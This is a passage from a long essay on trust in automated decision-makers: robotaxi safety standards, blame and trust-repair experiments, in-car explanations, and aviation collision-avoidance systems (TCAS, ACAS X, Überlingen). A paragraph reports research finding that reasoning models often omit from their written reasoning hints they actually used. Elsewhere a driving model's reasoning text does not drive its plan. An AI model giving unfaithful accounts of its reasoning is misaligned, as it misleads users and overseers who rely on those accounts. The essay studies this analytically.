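Slotkin's figure amounts to about 42,000 deaths a year. In a hypothetical case where driverless cars took over a tenth of all driving and halved the deaths per mile, they would save about 2,100 people a year. Waiting five years for a version that was five times as safe would mean about 10,500 more deaths in the meantime.

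The third step is the weakest, because people's answers to a questionnaire don't stop robotaxis from operating, and production, regulation and price also limit how fast the fleets can grow. A lenient standard could even slow adoption. Liu and colleagues point out that cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still have many crashes, and the public reaction might discourage people from using them for years.

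A strict standard also has better justifications than discomfort with machines. Research on risk has long found that people accept less risk when a technology is new, hard to control or capable of catastrophe. These findings describe what people feel, so a moral argument also requires reasons why those feelings would be right.

When a fleet is new and has driven too few miles to prove much, a regulator could reasonably wait for a larger apparent advantage as a margin of safety. The case for waiting weakens as the fleet drives more miles.

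Shared software is a more lasting reason for concern because one faulty update can reach every car at once. A fleet could match human drivers' average safety record over many years and still have a small chance of causing enough crashes in one week to overwhelm hospitals. Testing updates on a few cars first would directly reduce this risk, but requiring a better average record might not.

An imposed risk, like the one cyclists and pedestrians face, justifies a stricter standard mainly when the people exposed to it gain little or face more danger than before. Slotkin's argument is therefore strongest for a fleet with a long record of being safer for every group on the road, and weak for a new company that asks for the same trust.

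### Who gets the blame

Experiments on how people judge fault after a crash seem to conflict. Liu, Du and Xu (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, gave 1,267 people written accounts of crashes. Participants judged a crash more severe when it involved a self-driving car, even if someone else had caused it. Liu and Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, studied cars that a person and a machine drive together. People assigned more blame when the machine caused a crash than when the human caused an equivalent one.

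In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants read about a car with two drivers, one in charge and one able to intervene, that killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received more of the blame, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

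Liu and Du compared a crash caused by a machine with one caused by a human, while Awad and colleagues compared a human and a machine driver in the same crash. Someone could judge a machine more harshly when it errs alone and still hold the human responsible when both fail, perhaps because the human was there to catch the machine's mistakes.

For cars that need a supervising driver, the second pattern could lead people to blame manufacturers too little. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might not put enough pressure on companies to fix faulty automation, and suggested that federal safety rules might be needed. A robotaxi has no driver to blame, so the harsher judgements in the other experiments are probably a better guide to how people would react to its crashes.

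### How trust recovers after a malfunction

Trust can return quickly if nothing else goes wrong. In *The More You Know*, Kraus and colleagues (2020) measured drivers' trust repeatedly during automated drives in a simulator. Trust rose as the drive went on, fell after a malfunction and recovered during further trouble-free driving. In a second experiment, trust did not fall in this way among drivers who had received clear information about the system's limits beforehand.

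A warning may help because the driver then expects a later failure. It may also keep people from trusting the car too much at the start, so they lose less trust when it fails. But people in a simulator cannot be injured, and the recovery in trust took place within a single session. Kaufman and colleagues cite research in which lost trust was hard to regain and the loss lasted well beyond the error. They also cite evidence that a mistake by the car damages trust more than trouble caused by other drivers or road conditions.

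A machine can regain people's trust after an error through what it tells them, but timing matters. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), 319 people followed a robot through a virtual office. The robot guided them badly and later offered to guide them out in an emergency. An apology, a promise to do better or an additional reason to trust the robot could restore trust if it came when the robot asked them to follow again, but not if it came straight after the mistake.

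Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes. None of the four repair strategies they tested fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy. By the end, apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

People may be less forgiving of machines partly because they doubt that machines learn. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) propose that people will trust and rely on an algorithm more if they see its errors as opportunities for it to learn. A driverless fleet would fit this description well, since one correction can reach every car, but only if the company makes the correction.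 An apology or promise can restore trust even when nothing has changed, leaving people with more trust in the machine than its performance justifies.

### Following a robot that has just failed

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) examined whether people trust robots too much in an emergency. A robot guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it navigate badly on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the route they knew.

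Some participants may have assumed that researchers would not put them in real danger. That would make the result less worrying, but passengers may make the same assumption about a robotaxi company or the city that let it operate. Logg and colleagues describe an older example outside an emergency, in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", even after they had seen the system err.

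The choices people faced probably explain much of the difference between these results and algorithm aversion. Dietvorst's participants had time to think, saw the correct answer after every prediction and could easily use their own judgement instead. Robinette's participants heard an alarm and had a robot that seemed able to guide them. The robot had also made its earlier mistake in a calmer situation, so they may have thought the mistake was weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency.

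A robotaxi passenger can be in both positions on the same day. When the car edges into a junction that looks unsafe, the passenger has a second or two to react, can't reach a steering wheel and can't tell whether the car has detected something they missed. Most will probably sit still. That evening, when they could take a bus or a taxi instead, the same person may decide never to ride in a robotaxi again.

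Opacity makes people more likely to trust a machine too much or too little, because if they don't know why it failed, they can't tell where it is likely to fail next. A passenger who learns that the car swerved because it misread temporary lane markings can avoid trips through road works and keep using it elsewhere. Without that explanation, the passenger has to decide whether to trust the car everywhere or nowhere.

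## Experiments that give people an explanation

To calibrate passengers' trust, an explanation has to raise it when the car drives well and lower it when the car drives badly. But in nearly all the driving experiments that measured trust, the simulated car drove well. These experiments can show whether explanations increase trust in good driving, but not whether the same explanations would also increase trust in bad driving. The best evidence on that comes from other tasks.

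### What the car is doing and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested spoken messages on 64 university students in a driving simulator. The students drove, but the car braked by itself when a hazard such as debris or a jaywalker appeared. About a second before it braked, some students heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing.

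Students who heard the reason accepted the system more than those who did not. Students who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, running off the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. Students who heard both messages drove most safely but also had the most negative feelings, perhaps because they had too much to take in.

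Of the six driving measures, only running off the road differed significantly between the groups. If the messages had no effect, there would be about a 6 percent chance of a difference this large on at least one of six independent measures. The result matters more for cars that people supervise than for robotaxis, whose passengers do not steer.

### Explanations before and after the action

In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) had 32 people take four simulated drives in a fully self-driving car. Each drive included three unexpected events, such as a change of route or an encounter with a police vehicle. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds in advance ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and on a third, the explanation came within a second after the action. On the remaining drive, the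 voice explained the plan in advance and asked for permission.

In Du and colleagues' experiment, people gave the car the highest trust ratings when it explained its action first and then acted without asking. When the researchers pooled the early and late explanations, trust was no higher than with no explanation. They think timing is why an earlier experiment by Körber and colleagues, in which explanations came after the events, improved people's sense of understanding but not their trust.

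Neither anxiety nor mental workload changed significantly. Anxiety averaged only 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so there was little to reduce. The drives also contained different events, which may account for some of the difference in trust. The drive without explanations included a vehicle swerving ahead, while the one with early explanations included an oversized vehicle in the road.

The car seemed less intelligent when it asked for permission than when it explained in advance. But in the prediction experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, a little control made people much more willing to use a model. Those people had time to think, while people in the simulator had to judge a traffic situation within seconds.

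An early explanation is often impossible when a passenger would most want one. At 30 mph, a car travels about 300 feet in seven seconds. Software can announce a detour that far ahead, but not a stop for a child who has just come out from behind a parked SUV. The explanation for an emergency stop will usually have to come afterwards, and Du and colleagues found no benefit to trust from explanations given after the car had acted.

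### Routine and surprising manoeuvres

An explanation should matter more for an unexpected manoeuvre than for a routine one. Research Live's *Put your trust in an automated car* gives the example of a car that stops at an empty crosswalk, waits five seconds and drives on. A passenger who knows the car stops whenever anyone is near the crosswalk or sidewalk has less reason to suspect a malfunction. Michigan Robotics' *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers* similarly comments that people lose trust in machines that don't behave as they expect.

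The idea is plausible, but few experiments have tested it. Every event in the study by Du and colleagues was unexpected, so it can't show whether explanations of routine actions would have helped less. *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations for following another vehicle, changing lanes and emergency braking. Each of the 270 participants watched videos of one manoeuvre with no explanation, with a neutral explanation and with the same explanation in more comforting words. Explanations affected trust, and the effect did not differ significantly between manoeuvres. Explanations had no significant effect on whether people intended to use such a car.

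This was a weak test, because people who watched emergency braking perceived no more risk than people who watched one car follow another. Also, an emergency stop can be frightening without being puzzling if the passenger can see the obstacle.

Jin and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with the explanations in the emergency braking videos, and they suggest that people may want more transparency in riskier situations. But satisfaction did not depend significantly on whether the video contained an explanation, so the higher ratings are poor evidence that people wanted one.

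*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested when a car should give its passengers information. In virtual reality, 41 people rode in the passenger seat, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. On some rides, a voice commented on every event as soon as it happened. On others, it commented selectively, reporting an emergency vehicle immediately, saving news of a delay for a pause in the phone task, and not mentioning a pedestrian whom the passenger could see crossing.

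Passengers found the selective voice less of an interruption (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale) but also less useful (3.71 against 4.51). Average trust was almost identical, at about 4.95. The averages hide a difference between events, though:

| Average trust (1 to 7) | Comment on every event | Selective comments |
|---|---|---|
| More important events, such as a pedestrian crossing | 5.3 | 5.1 |
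| Less important events, such as a mild slowdown | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The difference in pattern was statistically significant, although the effect on trust was not significant for any single event. This difference suggests that people prefer to hear about important events and not minor ones. But the researchers chose the events for their importance, not for how surprising they were.

Some passengers were glad not to hear about the obvious, but one complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." The more people already trusted driverless cars, the more appropriate they rated the selective voice relative to the constant one (r = 0.79). A company that cut back its messages to please confident riders might therefore unsettle nervous ones.

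### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman and colleagues found that wrong explanations made identical driving look worse. They showed each of 232 people nine short simulated scenes, with three versions of each scene. One version had a correct explanation, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave a wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action, such as merging right when the car was braking.

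| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong reason and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

A passenger who hears a wrong explanation can reasonably think less of the driving. If the explanation reflects what the driving software detected, calling a pedestrian a cyclist is evidence that the software confuses the two, and another such mistake might cause a crash. If a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake is evidence only about that program. Passengers usually can't tell which system the car has.

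The experiment had no version without explanations, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. Participants also saw each drive three times with different explanations, which made the mistakes easier to notice. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss mistakes in explanations and believe the system. A passenger looking at a phone could easily miss such mistakes too.

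People were less willing to rely on the car in scenes they rated as more dangerous but, after accounting for danger, more willing in scenes they rated as harder to drive. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes but less in dangerous ones, perhaps because people were already uneasy in the dangerous scenes. The separate effects of danger and difficulty are uncertain because the two were strongly correlated (r = 0.69) across only 24 scenes.

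The danger implied by the mistake had a clearer effect. Confidence in the car's driving was 0.45 points lower when the explanation named a manoeuvre that would have caused an accident than when it named one that would have been harmless. So people seem to react to what might have happened if the car had done what the voice announced.

### How specific an explanation should be

A company could avoid visible mistakes by making its explanations vague. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this with 39 people, who each took three virtual rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the explanations used general words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any errors in what the car had recognised. The explanations on the other two rides were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. A typical mistake was to call a car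 a van. The car obeyed the road rules and avoided collisions on every ride.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People did not feel safer with vague explanations than with specific ones that included a single mistake. Anxiety rose significantly only when half the explanations were wrong. Specific explanations therefore seem to have little downside if the car is accurate.

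Omeiza and colleagues call the errors inconsequential because they did not affect the driving, and question whether passengers need to hear about them. But a real car that misidentified half of what it mentioned would probably be dangerous, so people were right to become anxious. Vague explanations would sound the same whether the car recognised everything or almost nothing, and passengers would stay calm either way.

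### Letting passengers ask

A car could answer people's questions instead of giving everyone the same explanation. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) first collected more than 300 questions from 17 people who watched videos they believed came from an autonomous vehicle. Some videos showed crashes or near-crashes. People asked what had happened and how such vehicles work, and some challenged the vehicle's decisions.

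In a second study, 83 people watched similar videos and took a quiz on what had happened. Those who received no explanation had a median score of 56.7, and those who read a ready-made explanation scored 65.1. People who could only ask questions scored 58.3, which was not significantly better than no explanation. People who read the ready-made explanation and could also ask questions scored 65.1, the same as those who only read it.

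Questions alone probably helped so little because people did not know what to ask. Only 42 percent of their questions were about the events in the video. The language model, a version of GPT-3 that is now several years old, answered about 95 percent of those questions correctly. On general questions about autonomous vehicles, it answered only 61 percent correctly for people who had no ready-made explanation and 48 percent for people who had one.

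The study measured understanding, not trust, but it also contains a good example of an unfaithful explanation. The videos actually came from cars with human drivers. When asked why the car had got so close to the one in front, the language model generated a first-person reply that its attention had been on communication. The reply attributed a human driver's failing to an autonomous car.

### When an explanation is evidence

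An explanation is evidence that a decision was right only if people are more likely to hear it after a good decision than after a mistake. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the decision was right = odds before the explanation × (chance of this explanation after a right decision ÷ chance of it after a mistake)

Suppose a car stops suddenly, and the passenger thinks a justified stop and a malfunction are equally likely. If the screen shows a sensible reason after 95 percent of justified stops but only 20 percent of malfunctions, seeing such a reason raises the probability that the stop was justified to 83 percent. If the screen also shows one after 95 percent of malfunctions, the probability should stay at 50 percent.

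People don't reliably distinguish explanations that inform them from explanations that don't. Omeiza and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations, which contain no real information, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. In a car, a placebo might be "Braking because conditions require it." In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, adding comforting words to the neutral explanation gave people no more information but improved their emotional experience by 0.18 points on a five-point scale.

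Real explanations can also make people trust wrong advice. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* found that explanations directly reduced how often consulting an AI led people to wrong decisions. But they also increased it indirectly, by raising trust in the AI's competence and making people see it as more responsible for the decision, which led them to rely on it too much. The paper found no comparable effects on how often consulting the AI helped.

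It is hard to say how common this is. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* calls the evidence on whether explanations reduce overreliance inconclusive, at least for explanations that list the factors behind a prediction. The effect may depend largely on whether people can check the explanations. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted an AI more also used its explanations more, although the correlation was small (r = 0.26). Some participants looked for logical fallacies in the explanations to judge whether to trust the AI, which works only if wrong answers tend to come with bad arguments.

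### Whether explanations improve decisions

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between categories. People who saw an AI's prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who saw the prediction alone (7,706 participants). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction.

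Even the small gain may be an overestimate, because Haag found larger improvements in studies with a higher risk of bias. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether people saw which factors had influenced the prediction, what would have changed it, or similar examples.

Better average performance can also hide an increase in overreliance. In an invented example, an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without explanations, people accept 75 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, so they get 70 questions right. Explanations raise both rates by 15 percentage points, so people get 79 right but accept 13 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 10. They could have got 80 right by accepting every answer without any explanations. To do better than 80, they would need explanations that helped them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

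A robotaxi passenger can't reject a single decision this way, so overreliance would mean continuing to ride in an unsafe car because its explanations sound good. A driver who supervises a partly automated car can overrule it, but could brake too late if they trust the car more than it deserves.

### Cars that write out their reasoning

Driving models that reason partly in language can produce their own explanations. A typical model takes in camera images and the car's speed and route, writes a short passage such as "a cyclist is ahead, so slow down and leave space", and then generates the points of the planned path. Because the text comes first, it can influence the path, unlike a caption that another program writes after the car has acted. But the model still has the images, speed and route when it generates the path, so the path may depend almost entirely on them.

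Training does not guarantee that the text influences the path. Developers can train such a model on recorded drives paired with reasons that a person or another AI wrote afterward. The model can learn to write convincing reasons and plan good paths without basing the paths on the reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg described much the same problem in text generators.

As in the erasure test, researchers can delete the written reasoning, or change "the light is red" to "the light is green", and see whether the path changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) trained driving models with different pieces of information removed. The models planned much worse without information about the car's motion and route, but their planning changed only slightly without the written reasoning. Song and colleagues propose that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the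 plan.

General-purpose language models have a similar weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model used the hint to reach its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

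These tests show whether the text affects the path, but not whether the text is correct. If the path stays the same without the text, the model did not need it, but the text may still have described the scene and the plan correctly. Text that does control the path can be wrong about the road. If a model misreads a green light, writes "the light is red" and brakes because of that text, its explanation is faithful but its decision is a mistake.

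Developers can also reward a model during training when its written explanation matches its driving path. This should reduce obvious mismatches, such as announcing a merge while braking, which damaged confidence most in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. It would not ensure that the stated reason was the real one, and it could make the remaining unfaithful explanations harder to notice.

An unfaithful explanation that sounds right can be worse than none. Suppose a car brakes for a shadow at road works, and the screen shows "Slowing for a worker." Without the message, the passenger would wonder whether something had gone wrong and might report it. Instead, they may conclude that the car detected a worker they had missed, and trust it more at the next road works. An engineer who reads the same message in the log may also move on without finding the fault.

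## Pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors who act on machine advice

Airlines expect pilots to obey a machine that gives no reasons. When two aircraft get dangerously close, a voice in the cockpit calls "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and the crew has seconds to act. Air traffic controllers and doctors usually have longer to consider a machine's advice, but they often can't check it either. All three groups have training that passengers lack, so their behaviour gives some idea of what training can do when there is no useful explanation.

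### How the cockpit system chooses an order

Large passenger aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots spoken warnings. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the last layer of protection, after flight planning and air traffic control. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates their positions and projects their paths and its own aircraft's path forward in straight lines. If another aircraft may come too close, a traffic alert prompts the crew to look for it. If the danger grows, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed.

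TCAS chooses an order by simulating a climb and a descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft must pass at least 400 feet apart. An order not to climb would leave too small a gap, so TCAS orders a descent at 1,500 feet per minute rather than 2,500. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

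Experts wrote the rules that TCAS follows and can trace any order back to them, so it is not opaque in the way a neural network is. But a pilot with five seconds to respond can't do this, and is hardly better informed than a passenger whose automated car has just braked.

Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if only one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond. Much of the benefit therefore depends on crews following its advice.

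### How often pilots obey

Pilots follow advisories less reliably than their training requires. For its *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020), EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, used radar to check a year of advisories over the core of Europe, covering about 9 million flight hours, and sorted the responses by whether the aircraft moved in the right direction and fast enough. FlightGlobal reports that eight seconds after the first advisory, only 38 percent of crews were complying correctly. Nearly 24 percent had not followed the advisory or had responded too weakly, and 33 percent were moving in the opposite direction.

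Pilots responded correctly much more often when advisories lasted at least 12 seconds, but almost a third of their responses were still wrong. Correct compliance was lowest for orders to climb or descend, where it never exceeded 30 percent.

Other measures give lower rates of disobedience. Fortune (2015) describes an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 percent for follow-up alarms. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, in which pilots had not followed 15 percent of advisories and had done the opposite in 6 percent of cases. Part of the gap must come from what each method counts. A pilot who began to climb after seven seconds, and too gently, would probably report having obeyed, but the radar study would record a failure. Some of the "opposite" responses may also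 only have been slow, because an aircraft that is already climbing keeps climbing until the pilot reacts to an order to descend.

The radar study did not investigate why crews failed to comply, but in the survey the main reason, accounting for 45 percent of the advisories not followed, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. Ignoring an advisory for this reason is often sensible. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that in some situations more than 80 percent of American TCAS alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of all alerts come from aircraft deliberately passing 500 feet above or below each other in good visibility. A pilot who ignores such an alert will nearly always be right, but the habit becomes dangerous when the pilot is looking at the wrong aircraft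 or the other aircraft does something unexpected.

Gaps in training also matter. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train for crossing advisories, which send an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30 percent of the time. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with unannounced alerts. Airbus offers two functions as a more direct remedy. One reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace, and the other uses the autopilot and flight guidance to help crews follow them, but neither gives the crew more explanation of why an advisory was issued.

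It is unclear how much the disobedience reduces safety. EUROCONTROL says its radar study was not well suited to measuring this, and none of the incidents in the earlier study led to an accident.

### The collision over Überlingen

One accident shows what can happen when people disobey machine advice. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft while working at two desks. Technicians had switched off a system that would have shown a warning on the controller's screen.

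Less than a minute before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but their TCAS issued an advisory to climb. They followed the controller. The Boeing's crew also descended, following an advisory from their own TCAS. The controller, who knew of neither advisory, repeated the instruction to descend and told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, 52 of them children.

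German investigators mainly blamed failings in Swiss air traffic control and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the system's advice, but its design relied too heavily on their doing so. Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting the Tupolev's descent and changing the Boeing's order from descend to climb. The software's rules did not allow that reversal at the time, and engineers later changed them.

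Aviation authorities have since removed the ambiguity. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once controllers learn that a crew is responding to an advisory, they must stop directing that aircraft's separation from others.

The rule makes sense even for pilots who trust their own judgement more than the machine's. TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, and neither crew knows what the other has been told, so a pilot who improvises, however skilfully, may still fly into the path of one who is obeying. An explanation might have saved the Tupolev, since its crew would probably have climbed if they had known that the Boeing had orders to descend. But they would have had to weigh that message against a controller's voice with well under a minute left, whereas they could have acted on a practised rule at once.

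### Advice from a table of numbers

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, is closer to the opaque systems in driverless cars. Its designers built a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and had a computer work out the advice with the lowest penalty for every situation, rather than writing rules for when to climb. RTCA, the American standards body, accepted it as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

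The model describes a situation by the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the two paths cross. Near collisions carry a very large cost. Alerts, and changes of direction after an alert, carry small ones. von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, give the calculation as

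T(s, a, t) = c(s, a) + average of [lowest T(s′, a′, t − 1)]

where T is the total expected cost of giving advice a in situation s with t seconds left, and c is the immediate cost. The average covers everything that might happen in the next second, on the assumption that the system then gives the best available advice a′. The computer starts at the moment of crossing, where it knows the cost of each outcome, and works backwards one second at a time.

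Kochenderfer and colleagues say the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, ACAS X looks up its situation in this table every second and picks the advice with the lowest penalty. If it is unsure of the other aircraft's exact position, it averages over the possibilities.

Engineers can read every number in the table and every assumption behind it, and they can plot parts of it as a map of which advice applies where. However, no entry includes a reason, and some of the advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years.

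### Alerts that looked wrong

Surprisingly, when two level aircraft approach each other at almost the same altitude, ACAS X sometimes waits where TCAS would issue an advisory. To see why, suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision, 10 for an advisory and 50 for a reversal.

| | Chance of near collision | Chance of an advisory | Chance of a reversal | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a climb now | 0.3% | 100% | 30% | 30 + 10 + 15 = 55 |
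| Wait five seconds | 0.3% | 40% | 5% | 30 + 4 + 2.5 = 36.5 |

The risk of a near collision is the same, but waiting lets the system detect whether the other aircraft is drifting up or down, and often no order is needed.

The table can also produce an order to climb towards an aircraft overhead. A pilot might be climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, 200 feet below a level aircraft and ten seconds from passing it. If the pilot takes five seconds to react to an order and then manoeuvres at a quarter of the force of gravity, descending would leave the pilot's aircraft only about 50 feet below the other one. Climbing at 2,500 feet per minute would take it nearly 120 feet above. Engineers count anything under 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally as a near collision, so the climb is right, although it must feel like steering into the danger.

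Von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that an early version of the system could fall silent when aircraft were flying level at nearly the same height, with about 12 seconds or less before a potential collision. They trace this to the penalties used to calculate the table. The probability of the system falling silent in this way was at most 0.3 percent from any starting position they examined, but a pilot could easily take the silence to mean that the danger had passed. They also found cases in which an alert came on, went off and came on again.

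The system's worst behaviour was reversing its instructions to pilots. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the first version tested did this nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter, it reversed its instructions ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to separate the aircraft. It also issued 54 percent more crossing advisories, which pilots are reluctant to follow.

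### Making the advice acceptable

Holland and colleagues spent fifteen months correcting this over nine versions. They tested each version on millions of simulated encounters and on more than 100,000 real ones that had triggered TCAS. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually. They accepted a reversal only if the other aircraft had moved into the way after the first order, because otherwise the first order had been a poor choice.

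The designers changed the advice indirectly, by adjusting the penalties and having the computer calculate a new table. They raised the penalty for reversals and made it infinite for a second reversal in the same encounter. They also added a penalty that rose with the difference between what the pilot was already doing and what the system ordered, so the new table gave more orders such as "level off", which pilots often intended to do anyway. Compared with TCAS, the final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals, 53 percent fewer crossings and 59 percent fewer alerts overall.

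In theory, making the advice acceptable to pilots should have made it less safe. Within the same model, a computer that optimizes for both pilot acceptance and collision prevention can't find a safer table than one that optimizes only for collision prevention. Holland and colleagues say that they did not compromise safety and that all nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS. The last version left 1.48 percent of the original risk of a near collision, compared with 3.60 percent for TCAS. But they give no such figure for the first version, so we don't know how much safety was lost by making the advice acceptable. The loss may have been tiny, or safety may even have improved, since the first version's reversals did not always work.

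EUROCONTROL's later *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) found that ACAS Xa, the airliner version, was 16 to 24 percent safer than TCAS when pilots obeyed. Holland and colleagues found a much larger reduction in risk, 59 percent, but the two tests used different software and simulated airspace, so the later one does not settle the question either.

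The same report found a safety benefit of about 47 percent when one pilot did not follow the advisory. TCAS assumes that a pilot reacts after exactly five seconds, whereas ACAS X gains safety by allowing for pilots who react slowly or never. In the version that von Essen and Giannakopoulou studied, a pilot had a one in six chance of starting to comply in each second after an order to climb or descend. The average delay was therefore five seconds, and 11 percent of pilots had still not responded after twelve. When they assumed that pilots always reacted immediately, the highest probability of a near collision from any starting position fell about 30,000-fold.

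ACAS Xa gives an order in 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. According to EUROCONTROL, the encounters without an order involve aircraft that converge very slowly, and the lack of an order does not reduce safety. It recommends that training material warn pilots about these cases. The designers kept the vertical orders that pilots already knew from TCAS, and *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) says they did so to limit retraining and confusion.

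Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone propose a compromise for drones in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. They write that regulators are often wary, "sometimes rightly", of a fully optimised system because it is complex and hard to predict. They therefore keep a simple rule that steers the drone around the other aircraft by a given distance, and let the computer optimise only that distance. In their simulations this was safer than the same rule with a fixed distance. People can still understand the rule, though not why the computer chose a particular distance. Rudin would presumably want to know how much safety the fully optimised system would add.

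### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers who use advisory software are better subjects for a study of acceptance than pilots, because they can reject the advice, while pilots have a duty to follow the order they are given. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested whether controllers prefer advice that matches their own way of working. When two aircraft are on converging paths, there may be several safe solutions, such as turning one left or the other right, and controllers have their own habits in choosing among them.

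In one study, researchers recorded how 16 professional air traffic controllers solved a set of traffic conflicts. Later they showed the controllers similar traffic with advice that seemed to come from a machine. Some of the advice was a replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted these replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

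*MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project, reports that air traffic controllers rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 23.8 percent.

Controllers may have rejected their own solutions because they do not solve the same problem the same way twice, or because the display made a familiar solution hard to recognise, rather than out of prejudice against machines. Westin, Borst and Hilburn designed a further experiment with 14 controllers to examine these possibilities separately. Whatever the cause, if experts reject a quarter of their own decisions, a 25 percent rejection rate for a machine's advice in another study is weak evidence that they distrust the machine.

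The preference for matching advice is also less certain than the first experiment suggests. In *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), nine trainees accepted matching advice more often, and the effect was similar in size to that in the first experiment, but it was not statistically significant. With only nine people, an effect would have to be large to reach significance.

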